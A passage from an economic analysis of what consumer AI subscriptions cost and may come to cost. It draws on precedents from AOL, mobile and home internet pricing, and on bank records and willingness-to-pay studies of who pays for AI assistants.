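Some scholars think competition may not last. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that some AI applications could be natural monopolies, meaning one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more. He thought this most likely where development and computing costs are very high and where a product improves as more people use it. He argued that public oversight usually works better than competition in those cases.

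Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to keep an assistant up to date, and 100 million people subscribe. One company would need $8.33 a month from each subscriber to cover that cost. Two companies with 50 million subscribers each would need $16.67, because each has to train its own models. A regulated monopoly could in principle charge each subscriber $8.33 a month less.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sell advanced models, and their competition has already lowered some prices. OpenAI has the most users, but Constantin noted that Anthropic overtook it in revenue in the second quarter, even though Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has no consumer audience on ChatGPT's scale. Competing companies duplicate each other's training, but a monopoly would have less reason to improve its models or cut its prices.

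Narechania's argument could still become more persuasive. Investors are paying for much of the duplication, and if they stopped, some companies might merge or give up training the most advanced models. That four companies compete today is good evidence against regulating prices now, but weaker evidence against doing so in 2030.

Others argue that AI is becoming essential for school, work and dealing with government. That could justify helping people who can't afford it, even if the market is competitive. A subsidy or a guaranteed basic version would help them more directly than a price limit for everyone.

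Setting prices would require much more information than governments have now. A traditional utility regulator calculates the revenue a company may collect:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

For AI, the regulator would have to decide how much of a model's training cost belongs to household subscribers and how quickly the model loses its value. If the share for 50 million subscribers is $3 billion, spreading it over one year adds $5 to each monthly bill and spreading it over three years adds $1.67, and either choice would be defensible.

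The regulator would also have to set the allowance, the available models and how much of the allowance each request uses. Otherwise a company could obey a $20 price limit and halve what subscribers get. It would also be hard to choose a formula for lowering the price limit each year. The price of a fixed level of ability has recently fallen about 81% a year, based on the 5.3-fold estimate, while the cost of using the newest model has often risen.

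No national government appears to be proposing to set the price of consumer AI subscriptions. Narechania's later work with the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), considers a wider set of remedies, including rules to keep companies from favoring their own products. A right to move memories and chat history to another assistant would be a much smaller step than price regulation, and would make it easier for subscribers to leave a company that raised its price.

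### Signs of lower or higher bills

The best sign that bills will fall would be a large company cutting the price of its $20 plan and another matching the cut within a few weeks. A $5 plan from Anthropic would also be encouraging, because it would suggest that the company had spare chips. Other encouraging signs would be a response from OpenAI to Google's $4.99 price, or a company adding a useful agent to a cheap plan without raising the fee.

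Higher bills would become more likely if one of the four companies stopped selling to consumers, or if one could sustain a price rise because the others quickly followed. A cut in usage allowances may be an earlier sign. At the end of October, OpenAI was still offering what McNeal described as extended limits for dots. If those limits shrink after people have connected their accounts and come to depend on the agent, subscribers will have to pay more for the same help even if Plus still costs $20.

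## What happened to phone and internet bills

For thirty years, phone and internet companies have moved between metered pricing, usage allowances and flat fees, while the cost of carrying a call or a gigabyte kept falling. The history of their customers' bills is the best available guide to what might happen to a $20 AI plan.

### What households pay now

Mobile companies charge by the line, internet providers by the household and AI companies mostly by the person, so a direct comparison can mislead.

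| Service | Monthly price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI plan | $20 | One person |
| Cheap prepaid mobile plan | $9 | One line |
| Unlimited mobile plan from a major carrier | $55 | One line |
| All mobile service, household headed by someone aged 25 to 34 | $102 | One household |
| All mobile service, home-owning household | $125 | One household |
| 5G home internet, lowest price | $35 | One household |

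The plan prices come from the *2026 Wireless Affordability Tracker* (2026) by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group. CTIA uses the figures to argue against regulation and taxes, so it has a reason to make mobile service look cheap. For household spending, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2024 averages of $1,502 a year for homeowners, in its *Expenditures* series, and $1,221 for the younger households. The bill-payment firm doxo found a median of $96 a month among the 88% of households that pay for mobile service, according to Telecompetitor's *Americans Spending $96 Per Month on Mobile Service*.

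The $35 is a starting price, and many households pay more for home internet. Consumer price index weights, which reflect how much households spend on each item, can be used to estimate roughly how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring price change in the CPI* lists a weight of 1.340% for wireless service and 0.923% for internet service. At that ratio, a household that spends $100 a month on mobile service would spend about $69 on internet. Two adults with a $20 AI plan each would add $40 to the combined $169.

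### AOL drops its hourly charge

Until late 1996, America Online (AOL), the largest online service at the time, charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour. That December it began offering unlimited use for $19.95 a month. CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996) reported that AOL moved members to the new plan automatically unless they objected.

According to press clippings collected at Columbia University, two thirds of subscribers stayed within their five hours in May 1996, yet the average bill was $18, so the other third must have paid an average of about $34. The flat fee saved those heavy users about $14 a month and cost light users an extra $10, unless they asked to keep the old plan.

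People responded to unlimited pricing by staying online much longer. Average use rose from 14 minutes a day in September to 32 in December. AOL didn't have enough capacity, and many subscribers got only a busy signal. "We obviously underestimated the demand unlimited pricing would create," said Steve Case, AOL's chairman, in CNNfn's *AOL chief faces the music* (1997). AOL promised $160 million of new equipment. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General (1997) announced that AOL had also agreed with 36 states to refund customers who had struggled to connect and to stop advertising for a month.

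AOL kept its flat fee but raised it to $21.95 in April 1998. Case explained in CNNfn's *AOL hikes monthly fee* (1998) that the average member now spent 23 hours a month online, up from 7 before the flat fee, and that "each additional minute" added to AOL's costs. Advertising revenue was growing but didn't yet cover the cost of the extra use. ChatGPT's ads are in roughly the same position with the cost of agents. Netcom, which had pioneered unlimited pricing, had already given it up because it couldn't make money at $19.95.

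Other providers tried limiting use. AT&T's internet service tested disconnecting people after three hours of activity between 7 p.m. and midnight, according to CNNfn's *Ameritech ups 'Net price* (1998). This rule was better targeted than OpenAI's five-hour window because it applied only when the network was busy.

The research firm Yankee Group forecast that the average household's internet bill would drop from $16.80 in 1997 to $13.32 by 2000 as newcomers chose cheaper plans with fewer hours, according to The Spokesman-Review. But 80% of users at the time picked flat rates, and few AOL customers wanted its $4.95 plan for three hours. In July 2001 AOL raised the price of its unlimited plan again, to $23.90 a month. CBS News' *AOL Raising Unlimited Service Price* (2001) reported that the average member was by then online for up to 70 minutes a day.

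An hour on AOL cost about $2.57 before the change ($18 for 7 hours) and about 68 cents in 2001 ($23.90 for 35 hours). The price of an hour fell by almost three quarters while the typical bill rose by a third.

### Mobile plans go from minutes to gigabytes

On the first mobile plans, the price of a call depended on the time of day, the network the customer was calling and whether the operator billed by the second or the minute, according to *Impact of competition, investment and regulation on prices of mobile services* (Nicolle, Grzybowski and Zulehner, 2018). Operators then sold allowances of minutes, and they sold text messages singly or in bundles. Today most plans include unlimited calls, and the price depends on how much data they include.

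Phone companies stopped counting calls once calls used little of the network's capacity, and started counting data, which used a lot. OpenAI's new allowance follows the same logic by counting agent tasks but not quick chats with Instant.

Mobile data began with a flat fee. AT&T sold unlimited data for the first iPhone in 2007 and was charging $30 a month for it by 2008. *AT&T pulls the plug on unlimited iPads* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) reported that AT&T stopped offering the plan to new customers in June 2010, 40 days after extending it to the iPad. New customers could pay $15 for 200 megabytes or $25 for 2 gigabytes, plus $10 for each further gigabyte. Existing customers could keep the unlimited plan.

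For most people this was a price cut. AT&T said that 65% of its smartphone customers used less than 200 megabytes a month and 98% used less than 2 gigabytes. Someone who used 5 gigabytes would pay $55 instead of $30, but almost nobody used that much. Later, as people watched more video, they started to run out of data on allowances that had once looked ample.

Customers hated the result because they found it hard to guess how much data they would need and paid extra when they guessed too low. A 2014 estimate put the nationwide cost of choosing the wrong plan at $45 billion a year. Sprint and T-Mobile introduced new unlimited plans in the summer of 2016 and won millions of customers. Verizon had said it wasn't interested, but its growth slowed, and it introduced its own unlimited plan in February 2017 (Pressman, 2017, *Verizon To Offer Unlimited Wireless Data Plan After Long Resisting*). The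 plan cost $80 for one line, and Verizon might slow a customer's data after 22 gigabytes in a month.

American carriers tried charging for use, but competition pushed them back to a flat fee with a limit that few customers would notice. The new limit was eleven times the 2 gigabytes that had covered nearly everyone in 2010. This is evidence against the prediction that AI companies will charge ordinary subscribers by use, although the carriers needed almost seven years and a large increase in network capacity to return to unlimited plans.

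Verizon also charged $180 for four lines, or $45 each, 44% less than a single line. With the same discount, four $20 AI plans would cost a family $45 a month in total instead of $80. Google already lets relatives share some of its plans, but AI companies have otherwise done little to lower bills this way.

### The long-run record

The official wireless price index has fallen from 100 in December 1997 to about 48, as the investment firm Alhambra Partners noted, while prices in general have roughly doubled. The table gives more recent figures from CTIA and from two government producer price indexes, which track what sellers receive. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* series for home internet and its series for wireless.

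| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index, wireless service | Ten years to December 2025 | −19% |
| Consumer price index, everything | Ten years to December 2025 | +37% |
| Wireless revenue per subscriber | Since 2015 | −25% |
| Mobile data per subscriber | Since 2015 | About nine times as much |
| Price per gigabyte of mobile data | Since 2015 | −92% |
| Producer price index, wireless service | June 1999 to July 2026 | −57% |
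| Producer price index, home internet | December 2011 to May 2026 | −0.4% |

As the price per gigabyte fell, mobile customers took most of the gain as extra data. If they had kept using the same amount of data as in 2015 and the whole price fall had reached them, their bills would have dropped by 92% instead of 25%. Even the 25% may overstate the saving on a phone line, because cheap connections for watches and tablets can pull down the average.

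Americans used 159.3 trillion megabytes of mobile data in 2025, or about 39 gigabytes a month per person, according to *CTIA*, an IEEE ComSoc article on the latest survey by the trade group of that name. The total presumably includes home internet delivered over mobile networks, so a typical phone uses much less.

The price of home internet has barely changed since 2011, while other prices have risen by more than 40%. Its real price has therefore fallen by about 30%, and connections have become much faster. Nicolle and colleagues cite a study of Irish broadband plans from 2007 to 2013, which found that average prices also stayed flat while speeds rose dramatically.

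CTIA also reports a 4.1% fall in the wireless price index during 2025, but much of it seems to have come in December. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* series for all telephone service dropped from 94.0 in November to 91.5 in December. If landline prices held steady, that drop accounts for about three quarters of the year's fall in wireless prices.

### Why the index falls when the bill doesn't

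From 2010 to 2015, annual mobile spending rose 36% for families with one earner, from $808 to $1,100, and 19% for single people with a job, from $554 to $658, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet the wireless price index fell 13% over almost the same years, according to the bureau's *Price trends for wireless and landline phone services, December 2009–September 2015* (2015).

Both can be true. Spending rises when a family adds a line for a teenager or replaces a basic phone with a smartphone and a data plan. The index leaves out those decisions because it is meant to track the price of a fixed service.

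That is difficult because carriers rarely change the price of an existing plan. They withdraw it and sell a better one, as Brown and Smucker (2024), in *Alternative data sources for high-tech products in the CPI*, explain. The statisticians therefore estimate what each feature is worth. Every month they fit an equation to the plans on sale:

log(price) = h(Z)

Here Z is a list of the plan's features, such as its data allowance, and h is the relationship between features and price that month. The equation can predict the price of a plan that wasn't on sale yet or was no longer sold.

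Suppose a plan with 10 gigabytes cost $60 last month, and the equation predicted $72 for an unlimited plan. This month the carrier replaces the 10-gigabyte plan with an unlimited one, still at $60, and the equation now predicts $60 for it. The index records a 17% drop in the price of unlimited service, from $72 to $60, although the customer's bill hasn't changed.

The statisticians then combine the plans, giving each one a weight equal to its average share of spending over the two months:

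index change = (price ratio of plan 1)^(share 1) × (price ratio of plan 2)^(share 2) × …

If plans like this one make up 30% of spending and no other price changes, the index falls by 5.3%, since (60 ÷ 72)^0.3 is about 0.947.

The return of unlimited plans had this effect. Bloomberg's *Better Service, Same Prices for Broadband Could Weigh Down U.S. Inflation* (2019) reports that the wireless index fell 7% in March 2017, enough to hold down the national inflation rate for a year. Fierce Network reported that the index fell 12.9% over the twelve months to April 2017. Few customers can have seen savings that large on their bills.

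Until July 2025, statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusted for quality only when a new plan replaced an old one in their sample, according to the bureau's *Use of alternative data and methods in the CPI*. They now use nearly every plan on the market and separate unlimited high-speed data from unlimited data at a slower speed. A price index for AI subscriptions would similarly need to distinguish the best model from the weaker one a subscriber gets after reaching a limit.

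The adjustment is reasonable if people value the improvement. It is less helpful to someone who only wants to send messages and can no longer buy the smaller plan. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT as they did in 2023 is in a similar position, because the better models and agents in Plus don't reduce the $20 they pay.

### France gets a fourth mobile company

France is the clearest case of mobile bills falling. In 2011 three companies, Orange, SFR and Bouygues, ran all of its mobile networks. In January 2012 a broadband company called Free launched a fourth. Its main plan cost €20 a month, or €16 for its broadband customers, for unlimited calls and texts and 3 gigabytes of data, with no contract. A basic plan cost €2. Free said its prices were 2.5 times cheaper than the lowest elsewhere, according to Telecompaper's *Free Mobile makes aggressive entry on French mobile market* (2012).

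In 2011 the French paid 17% more than Americans for telecommunications, and by 2014 they paid 27% less, a 38% fall relative to American prices. These figures come from *Fighting brands and mobile phone plans* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of research by the economists Marc Bourreau, Yutec Sun and Frank Verboven. The mobile operator Free won a fifth of the French market within a few years of entering it.

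The three older companies had each avoided selling a cheap plan because the others would have copied it, and all three would have lost customers from their expensive plans. Free's arrival removed this reason to hold back, and each company launched a low-cost brand at about the same time. Bourreau and colleagues estimated that half of the benefit to consumers came from having Free's plans to choose from, 32% from the new low-cost brands, and 18% from stronger price competition.

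Nicolle and colleagues found a smaller role for competition. They studied the plans Orange sold from May 2011 to December 2014 and found that prices fell 8.7%, or 42.8% after adjusting for quality. They attributed 56.1% of the adjusted fall to the arrival of faster 4G networks, 23.4% to competition, and the rest to regulation and other factors. Nicolle worked for Orange as well as a university, and Orange had an interest in showing that investment matters more than new competitors. The data also leave out the people who saved most, those who left Orange for Free's €20 plan.

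The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Customers who stayed with their old company mostly got a better service for a slightly lower price, while those who switched to a cheap plan could cut their bills sharply.

Something similar has happened in the United States on a smaller scale. Resellers, which rent space on the big carriers' networks, now sell 2 gigabytes of data with some calls for as little as $8 a month. In 2010 AT&T charged $25 for that much data alone. In home internet, the new competitors are mobile companies, which added 3.4 million 5G home connections in 2025 while cable companies lost 1.7 million. CTIA cites a Wall Street Journal report that home internet prices fell 3%.

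Rules and subsidies also helped lower bills. Since 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile number when they switch carriers, which makes switching easier. A federal program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million poorer households until its money ran out in 2024. It did not make internet service any cheaper to provide, and those households' bills went back up when it ended.

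### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between mobile data and AI is the cost of extra use. A mobile network costs a great deal to build, but outside busy hours another gigabyte costs almost nothing to carry. An AI company that wants to serve twice as many tokens at its busiest time needs roughly twice as many chips, unless its models become more efficient. IP Carrier's *AI Inference Pricing* (2026), a post on a telecoms blog, makes the same point and predicts that most AI companies will combine a fixed fee with some charge for use. This makes a higher AI bill, or at least a tighter allowance, more likely.

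AOL is an exception, because each minute online cost it money. It kept its flat fee through a fivefold rise in use and raised the price only 20%, presumably because its cost per minute was falling quickly. But AOL's members could be online only while awake and at a computer, and a phone user can watch only one video at a time. An agent has no such limits, so an AI company can't count on use leveling off by itself.

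Networks also last longer than models. A cable company can lay a line once and speed it up later with new equipment at each end, while an AI company has to keep paying to train new models. That tends to make the AI bill higher.

Most of the other differences between AI subscriptions and phone or internet service favor a lower AI bill. Many homes have only one or two wired internet providers, and weak competition may partly explain why home internet prices have stayed flat for so long. In contrast, any household can subscribe to any of the big AI assistants. A fourth French mobile company needed a government license and a share of the limited radio spectrum. A new AI company needs neither, though it does need billions of dollars to train a leading model of its own.

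A company that sold access to an open-weight model would resemble a mobile reseller, but with two disadvantages. First, its model would usually be somewhat weaker than the best ones, whereas a reseller's customers use the same network as the big carrier's customers. (The carrier may slow the reseller's customers first when the network is busy.) Second, the company would compete with the free versions that all the big AI companies offer, whereas no large American carrier gives away a basic phone plan.

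Switching is easier too. For now, an AI subscriber can cancel in a few minutes and doesn't need a technician, a new phone or a new number.

The price of a given AI ability is also falling much faster than the price of mobile data did. Mobile data took about nine years to become 92% cheaper per gigabyte. If the price of a given AI ability keeps falling fivefold a year, as it has recently, the same drop would take about 18 months. The monthly bill could still rise or fall, depending on whether companies use the savings to cut prices or to improve the service.

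### More service or a lower bill?

The table shows what a $20 AI plan would cost if its price changed by the same percentage as the price of each of these earlier services.

| Earlier service | Period | Change in price | A $20 plan would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL's unlimited plan | December 1996 to July 2001 | +20% | $24 |
| US home internet | December 2011 to May 2026 | About 0% | $20 |
| Orange's mobile plans in France | May 2011 to December 2014 | −9% | $18 |
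| Major US carriers' unlimited plans | 2020 to 2025 | −19% | $16 |
| Cheap US prepaid mobile plans | 2020 to 2025 | −40% | $12 |

None of these prices fell nearly as fast as the cost of an hour online or a gigabyte of data. As costs fell, people more often got better service at a similar price than a much smaller bill. The home internet figure may slightly overstate the price drop, because the index can count faster connections as a price cut.

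The precedent therefore moderately supports the view that the standard AI plan will stay near $20 while the service grows and inflation slowly reduces its real price. It gives less support to a large cut in that plan's price, even if the cost of running the models keeps falling. People saved the most when their needs stayed modest and they were willing to move to a cheap plan, usually from a newer company or a reseller. The AI equivalent would be someone who mainly chats and leaves a $20 plan for a $5 one.

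## What people are willing to pay

Someone who leaves a $20 plan for a $5 one values the difference between them at less than $15 a month. Most Americans pay nothing, because the free version is good enough or they don't use AI at all. Bank records show roughly who pays and how much, while surveys and experiments give some idea of what everyone else might pay.

### What bank and card records show

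About 3% of Bank of America's customer households were paying for AI services in early 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The median paying household spent $20 in February. About 60% of paying households spent $20 or less a month, and 7% spent more than $100. The bank found these payments by searching card and bank-transfer records for AI companies' names. It left out corporate cards but included small-business clients, so some of the biggest bills may belong to people who use AI to earn a living.

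The average bill is probably well above the median. Suppose that of 100 paying households, 60 spend $20, 33 spend $40 and seven spend $150. The median is then $20 and the average about $36, and the seven biggest spenders account for 29% of the $3,570 total.

In the bank's report, the median amount that households paid rose 10.4% over a year, from about $18 to $20, and the number of paying households was 38% above its 2024 average. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public instead gave 10% as the increase in the number of paying households. The share of paying households spending $21 to $40 had grown by half since 2024. This could mean that more people were buying a second subscription, but a $20 plan plus sales tax also falls in that range.

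PNC, another large American bank, found a lower share. Its April *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reported that 2% of the bank's households had a generative AI subscription, up from 0.8% about a year earlier. Consumer Edge, a firm that analyzes card spending, found that between 2.4% and 3.7% of cardholders with incomes under $150,000 paid for AI in the first quarter of 2026, as did about 5% of those with higher incomes. Only 6% of OpenAI's paying customers in Consumer Edge's data also paid Anthropic.

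All three figures are probably too low, because bank records can miss people who subscribe to ChatGPT through an iPhone and pay Apple, or who use a card from another bank. Streaming offers a rough check. In CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC economist Brian LeBlanc compared the 2% with the roughly 25% of consumers who pay for streaming. Surveys usually find that at least three quarters of American households have a streaming service. If LeBlanc's 25% comes from the same kind of bank records, those records show only about a third of subscriptions, and the true share paying for AI was nearer 6% than 2%.

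The share has probably risen since then. ChatGPT's worldwide subscriber total grew by about 70% between February and December. If subscriptions among American households grew at the same rate, the share would have risen from 6% to about 10%. That estimate is very uncertain, but even at 10%, nine in ten households would have no subscription.

### Why surveys give higher figures

*AI Is Moving Beyond Free*, by the market research firm Parks Associates, reports that 22% of consumers in US homes with internet access said they used a paid version of a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% at the end of 2024. The firm acknowledges that some of these people have access through an employer.

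Employers' plans probably explain a lot of the difference, but the definition of "paid AI" matters too. The firm also found that households with security systems make up about two thirds of all paid AI users, according to Retail Customer Experience. The publication also reported that 15% of security system owners pay for AI features in their security service, such as a camera that can tell a person from a dog. A household could count those features, or a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Copilot, as paid AI without subscribing to a chatbot.

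The payments company Bango reported an average AI bill of $66 a month. People in its survey paid for about four AI products on average, for work and personal use, and 14% paid for eight or more. These figures can't describe ordinary Americans, because if each of the roughly 130 million US households spent $66 a month, the total would be $103 billion a year, about twice OpenAI's annualized worldwide revenue. Bango's respondents were almost certainly people who already subscribed to something.

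| Source | Who it counts | When | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | Its customer households | March 2026 | 2% |
| Bank of America Institute | Its customer households | Early 2026 | About 3% |
| Consumer Edge | Cardholders with incomes under $150,000 | First quarter of 2026 | 2.4% to 3.7% |
| Consumer Edge | Cardholders with higher incomes | First quarter of 2026 | About 5% |
| Parks Associates | People who say they use a paid version, including through work | Second quarter of 2026 | 22% |

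The bank and card figures are the better starting point for predicting household bills, even allowing for the subscriptions they miss. An employee whose company buys ChatGPT may value it highly, but their use of it is weak evidence that they would spend $20 of their own money on it.

### How long subscribers stay

As of March 2026, PNC's paying households had subscribed for an average of 6.7 consecutive months, up from 6.3 a year earlier. CBS News described this as an average subscription length of seven months, but the average completed subscription is probably longer, because these subscriptions were still running and many had just begun.

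A simple model gives a rough idea of how much longer. If the number of subscribers grows at a steady rate g each month and a steady share c of them cancel, then

average months so far = 1 ÷ (g + c).

According to CBS News, the share of households paying rose by about 155% in a year, which makes g about 0.078. For an average of 6.7 months, c has to be about 0.071. So about 7% of subscribers cancel each month, and a subscription lasts about 14 months. PNC's February issue gave the average so far as 7.5 months, which would imply that a subscription lasts about 18 months. The two issues are only two months apart, so the gap between 14 and 18 months suggests that these estimates are imprecise.

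If 7% of subscribers cancel each month, 58% of today's subscribers will have canceled within a year, although some may come back. The company has to replace them before it can grow. The earlier advertising example assumed that nobody ever cancels, which made a subscriber worth $240. With the same $12 monthly profit and discount factor, 7% monthly cancellation lowers that value to about $103. Companies therefore have less to lose by showing ads to people who might have subscribed.

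### An experiment with bids

Payment records can't show what nonsubscribers would have paid if the price were lower. Asking people directly is unreliable because they may name a low figure hoping for a bargain or a high one to please the researcher. Economists often use a bidding method instead, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964.

Each person states the most they would pay. The researcher then reveals a price that the bids could not have affected. Anyone who bid at least that much pays the revealed price rather than their bid, and everyone else buys nothing. Suppose a week's access to an assistant is worth $3 to someone. The table shows the outcome of three different bids they could make.

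| Price revealed | Bids $2 | Bids $3 | Bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Gains $2.00 | Gains $2.00 | Gains $2.00 |
| $2.50 | Buys nothing | Gains $0.50 | Gains $0.50 |
| $4.00 | Buys nothing | Buys nothing | Loses $1.00 |

A bidder who values the item at $3 could miss a good deal by bidding $2 or overpay by bidding $5. Bidding $3 never leaves them worse off than the other bids would, whatever the price turns out to be, so they have no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay.

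*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 530 people from 52 countries. Each participant talked to the same four AI models in each of four rounds, on topics such as their values and emotional wellbeing. After every round, they bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. The average bid was $2.96. The median was $2.50, or about $10.83 a month. Just over 18% of bids were zero.

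Bids varied more between participants than between models. Participants bid 43 cents a week more, or less than $2 a month, for a model trained on their own earlier preferences than for the ordinary version. After accounting for the model, the topic and any errors, about 62% of the remaining variation in bids came from differences between participants. Some people will pay for an assistant and others won't, and a moderately better model changes few of those decisions. Reliability mattered much more. When a model's first reply was an error message, the bid fell by $2.57, losing most of its value.

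Well under a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users pay anything for it, even though its models are much better than those in the experiment, which were mostly small versions of Meta's Llama. If real buyers behaved like these bidders, about half of users would pay $10.83 a month for one of those fairly weak models. Fewer people pay in practice partly because free assistants are available, and the experiment offered none. Someone who values an assistant at $11 a month will pay only $2 for it if a free one already gives them $9 of that value.

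The bids may also have been too high because nobody bought anything. Kirk and colleagues told participants the sale was real, then explained at the end that they couldn't provide subscriptions. Some participants also misunderstood the rules. Everyone answered two practice questions about what a bidder would pay, and each correct answer was associated with a bid about 50 cents a week lower. Still, the $10 limit kept a few enthusiasts from bidding more, and a modern assistant would presumably have attracted higher bids than a small Llama model did.

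### What an agent's work is worth

Agents are the main reason to expect willingness to pay to rise. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before about everyday jobs an agent could do, such as booking travel or adjusting the heating. Each person saw nine of 45 jobs, one from each of nine areas of life, and typed in the most they would pay for an automated version, both as a one-time payment and as a monthly subscription.

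The median amount people were willing to pay was $5 a month, and 30.5% of answers were zero. A quarter were $15 or more, and one person offered $5,000. The median varied by area.

| Area of life | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|
| Work | $8.99 |
| Communication, creative work, home, learning, physical health, personal finance | $5.00 each |
| Travel | $3.00 |
| Mental health and emotional support | $2.00 |

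These amounts add up to almost $44 a month, but that may not be what a household would pay for an agent that does everything. Participants considered each job separately, as though it were the only new bill, and would probably have offered less for the ninth subscription than for the first. But the study covered only one job per person in each area, so the figures could also understate the value of an agent that does many jobs within an area.

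The results give some support to selling one general agent rather than many small services. A person who would pay $5 for help in each of four areas might accept a single $20 plan. Someone who wants help only with travel would find $20 far too much and might prefer to pay per job, since the median one-time payment for a travel job was $5. At that price, a job that costs 75 cents to run, like the one described earlier, would leave a margin of $4.25.

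People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but trust did not predict how much they would pay. Each extra point of expected savings on a five-point scale was associated with 39% higher odds of paying anything per month and, among payers, an amount about 15% higher. An agent that finds a cheaper internet plan is therefore easier to charge for than one that is only pleasant to use.

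The survey probably overstates what most Americans would pay, because respondents didn't have to spend the amount they named and were unusually favorable to AI. Nearly 62% had a positive attitude toward it, and more than half used chatbots daily or several times a day. Since even this group's median answer was $5, most Americans probably wouldn't now pay $20 for an agent they have never tried. They might pay more after a month in which an agent saved them money.

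### What people would want in return for giving up AI

In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported the results of asking a sample of Americans to choose between keeping generative AI and being paid to go without it. Users wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million adult users. Particle.news' *Paid AI Use Edges Into U.S. Households as $20 Plans Gain Traction* attributes a higher estimate to Stanford, $172 billion a year, or about $110 a month for every American household.

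The $98 is the compensation people would want for losing every generative AI tool, including the free ones. It doesn't show that AI companies could charge $100 a month, because a $20 subscription buys only the improvement over the free version. Suppose free ChatGPT is worth $90 a month to someone and ChatGPT Plus is worth $98. That person would want $98 a month to give up AI altogether, but would pay no more than $8 a month for Plus.

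People also tend to demand more for something they have than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants. The owners wanted about $7 to give up a mug, while the others would pay about $3 for one. Income also matters, because a student with $30 left at the end of the month can't pay $98 for anything but can ask for that much to give something up. A few people who want thousands of dollars can also raise the average far above what the typical user wants.

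The estimates still suggest how much prices could rise if free versions disappeared. If one company withdrew its free version, its users would move to another, but if every company did, many people would have to choose between paying and having no assistant. Some who now pay nothing would probably accept $10 or $20 a month. Competition for free users therefore keeps bills down more than the low share of subscribers might suggest.

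### What would happen after a 25% price rise

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 43.5% would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to another company and 14.5% would stop using AI altogether. The 18 paying Claude users gave similar answers, except that only one would stop.

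Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month each, or $2,000 in total, and the price rises to $25. If they did what the survey respondents said they would, 43.5 would pay $25 and 21.7 would move to an $8 plan. The company would take in $1,087.50 and $173.60 from these groups, or about $1,260 a month in total, which is 37% less than before.

People threaten to cancel more often than they do, because canceling takes some effort and subscriptions renew automatically. A competitor might also raise its own price, which would remove the reason to switch. The table shows what would happen if fewer people left or downgraded than the survey suggests, with the ratio between the two groups unchanged. It assumes that serving a subscriber costs $8 a month on the main plan and $3 a month on the $8 plan.

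| Share who leave or downgrade | Monthly revenue | Left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| 56.5%, as in the survey | $1,261 | $848 |
| Half as many | $1,881 | $1,274 |
| A quarter as many | $2,190 | $1,487 |

If half as many people left as said they would, the price increase would lower revenue but raise profit, because the company would no longer pay to serve those who left. Revenue would avoid falling only if fewer than about 23 in 100 people left or downgraded. The difference between revenue and profit matters at OpenAI, which now puts revenue first.

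Only 69 people answered, so the share who would keep ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Even at the top of that range, 55%, the company would lose revenue. Recruitment is a bigger problem than sample size, because Awan and colleagues found respondents mainly through Reddit technology groups and professional networks. More than a third of the respondents were in South Asia, where an extra $5 a month is a much larger sacrifice than in the United States. Only 58 respondents had individual ChatGPT plans, so some of the 69 were apparently answering about a team plan.

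These users also knew the alternatives unusually well, since 82.4% used at least two assistants. Paying ChatGPT users rated it 3.87 out of 5 on average and free users rated it 3.72, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Subscribers who see so little difference between free and paid might really cancel.

The survey leaves out people who haven't subscribed yet. If 7% of subscribers cancel each month even without a price rise, most of those paying a year after one will have joined at the new price. A price rise could look successful for six months because existing customers are slow to leave, then gradually shrink the business as fewer new customers replace those who do.

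### Income, age and country

PNC's February issue compares subscription rates by income and generation. The income groups are thirds of the bank's customer households.

| Households with an AI subscription | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income third | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Middle third | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Highest-income third | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gen Z | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Millennials | 0.9% | 2.3% |
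| Gen X | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Boomers | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The highest-income third is five times as likely to subscribe as the lowest. PNC points out that the gap is widening, from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points, but subscriptions grew slightly faster among the poorest third (173%) than among the richest (153%). Bank of America Institute similarly found that median spending grew more than twice as fast in households earning $75,000 to $125,000 as in richer ones. We would expect both patterns if a product were slowly spreading from richer to poorer customers.

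A $20 subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.8% of a $30,000 income but 0.16% of a $150,000 one, so affordability must explain some of the gap. But it can't be the main reason most people don't subscribe, because 97% of PNC's highest-income households also had no AI subscription on record. Most of them could easily spend $20 a month and apparently saw no need to. A price cut would do little to persuade people at any income to subscribe if they are satisfied with the free version.

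Below about 60, age makes less difference than one might expect. The three younger generations in PNC's data subscribe at nearly the same rate. But Bank of America Institute found more paying households among Gen Z and younger millennials than among older millennials and Gen X, and it notes that some young people may be on a subscription their parents pay for.

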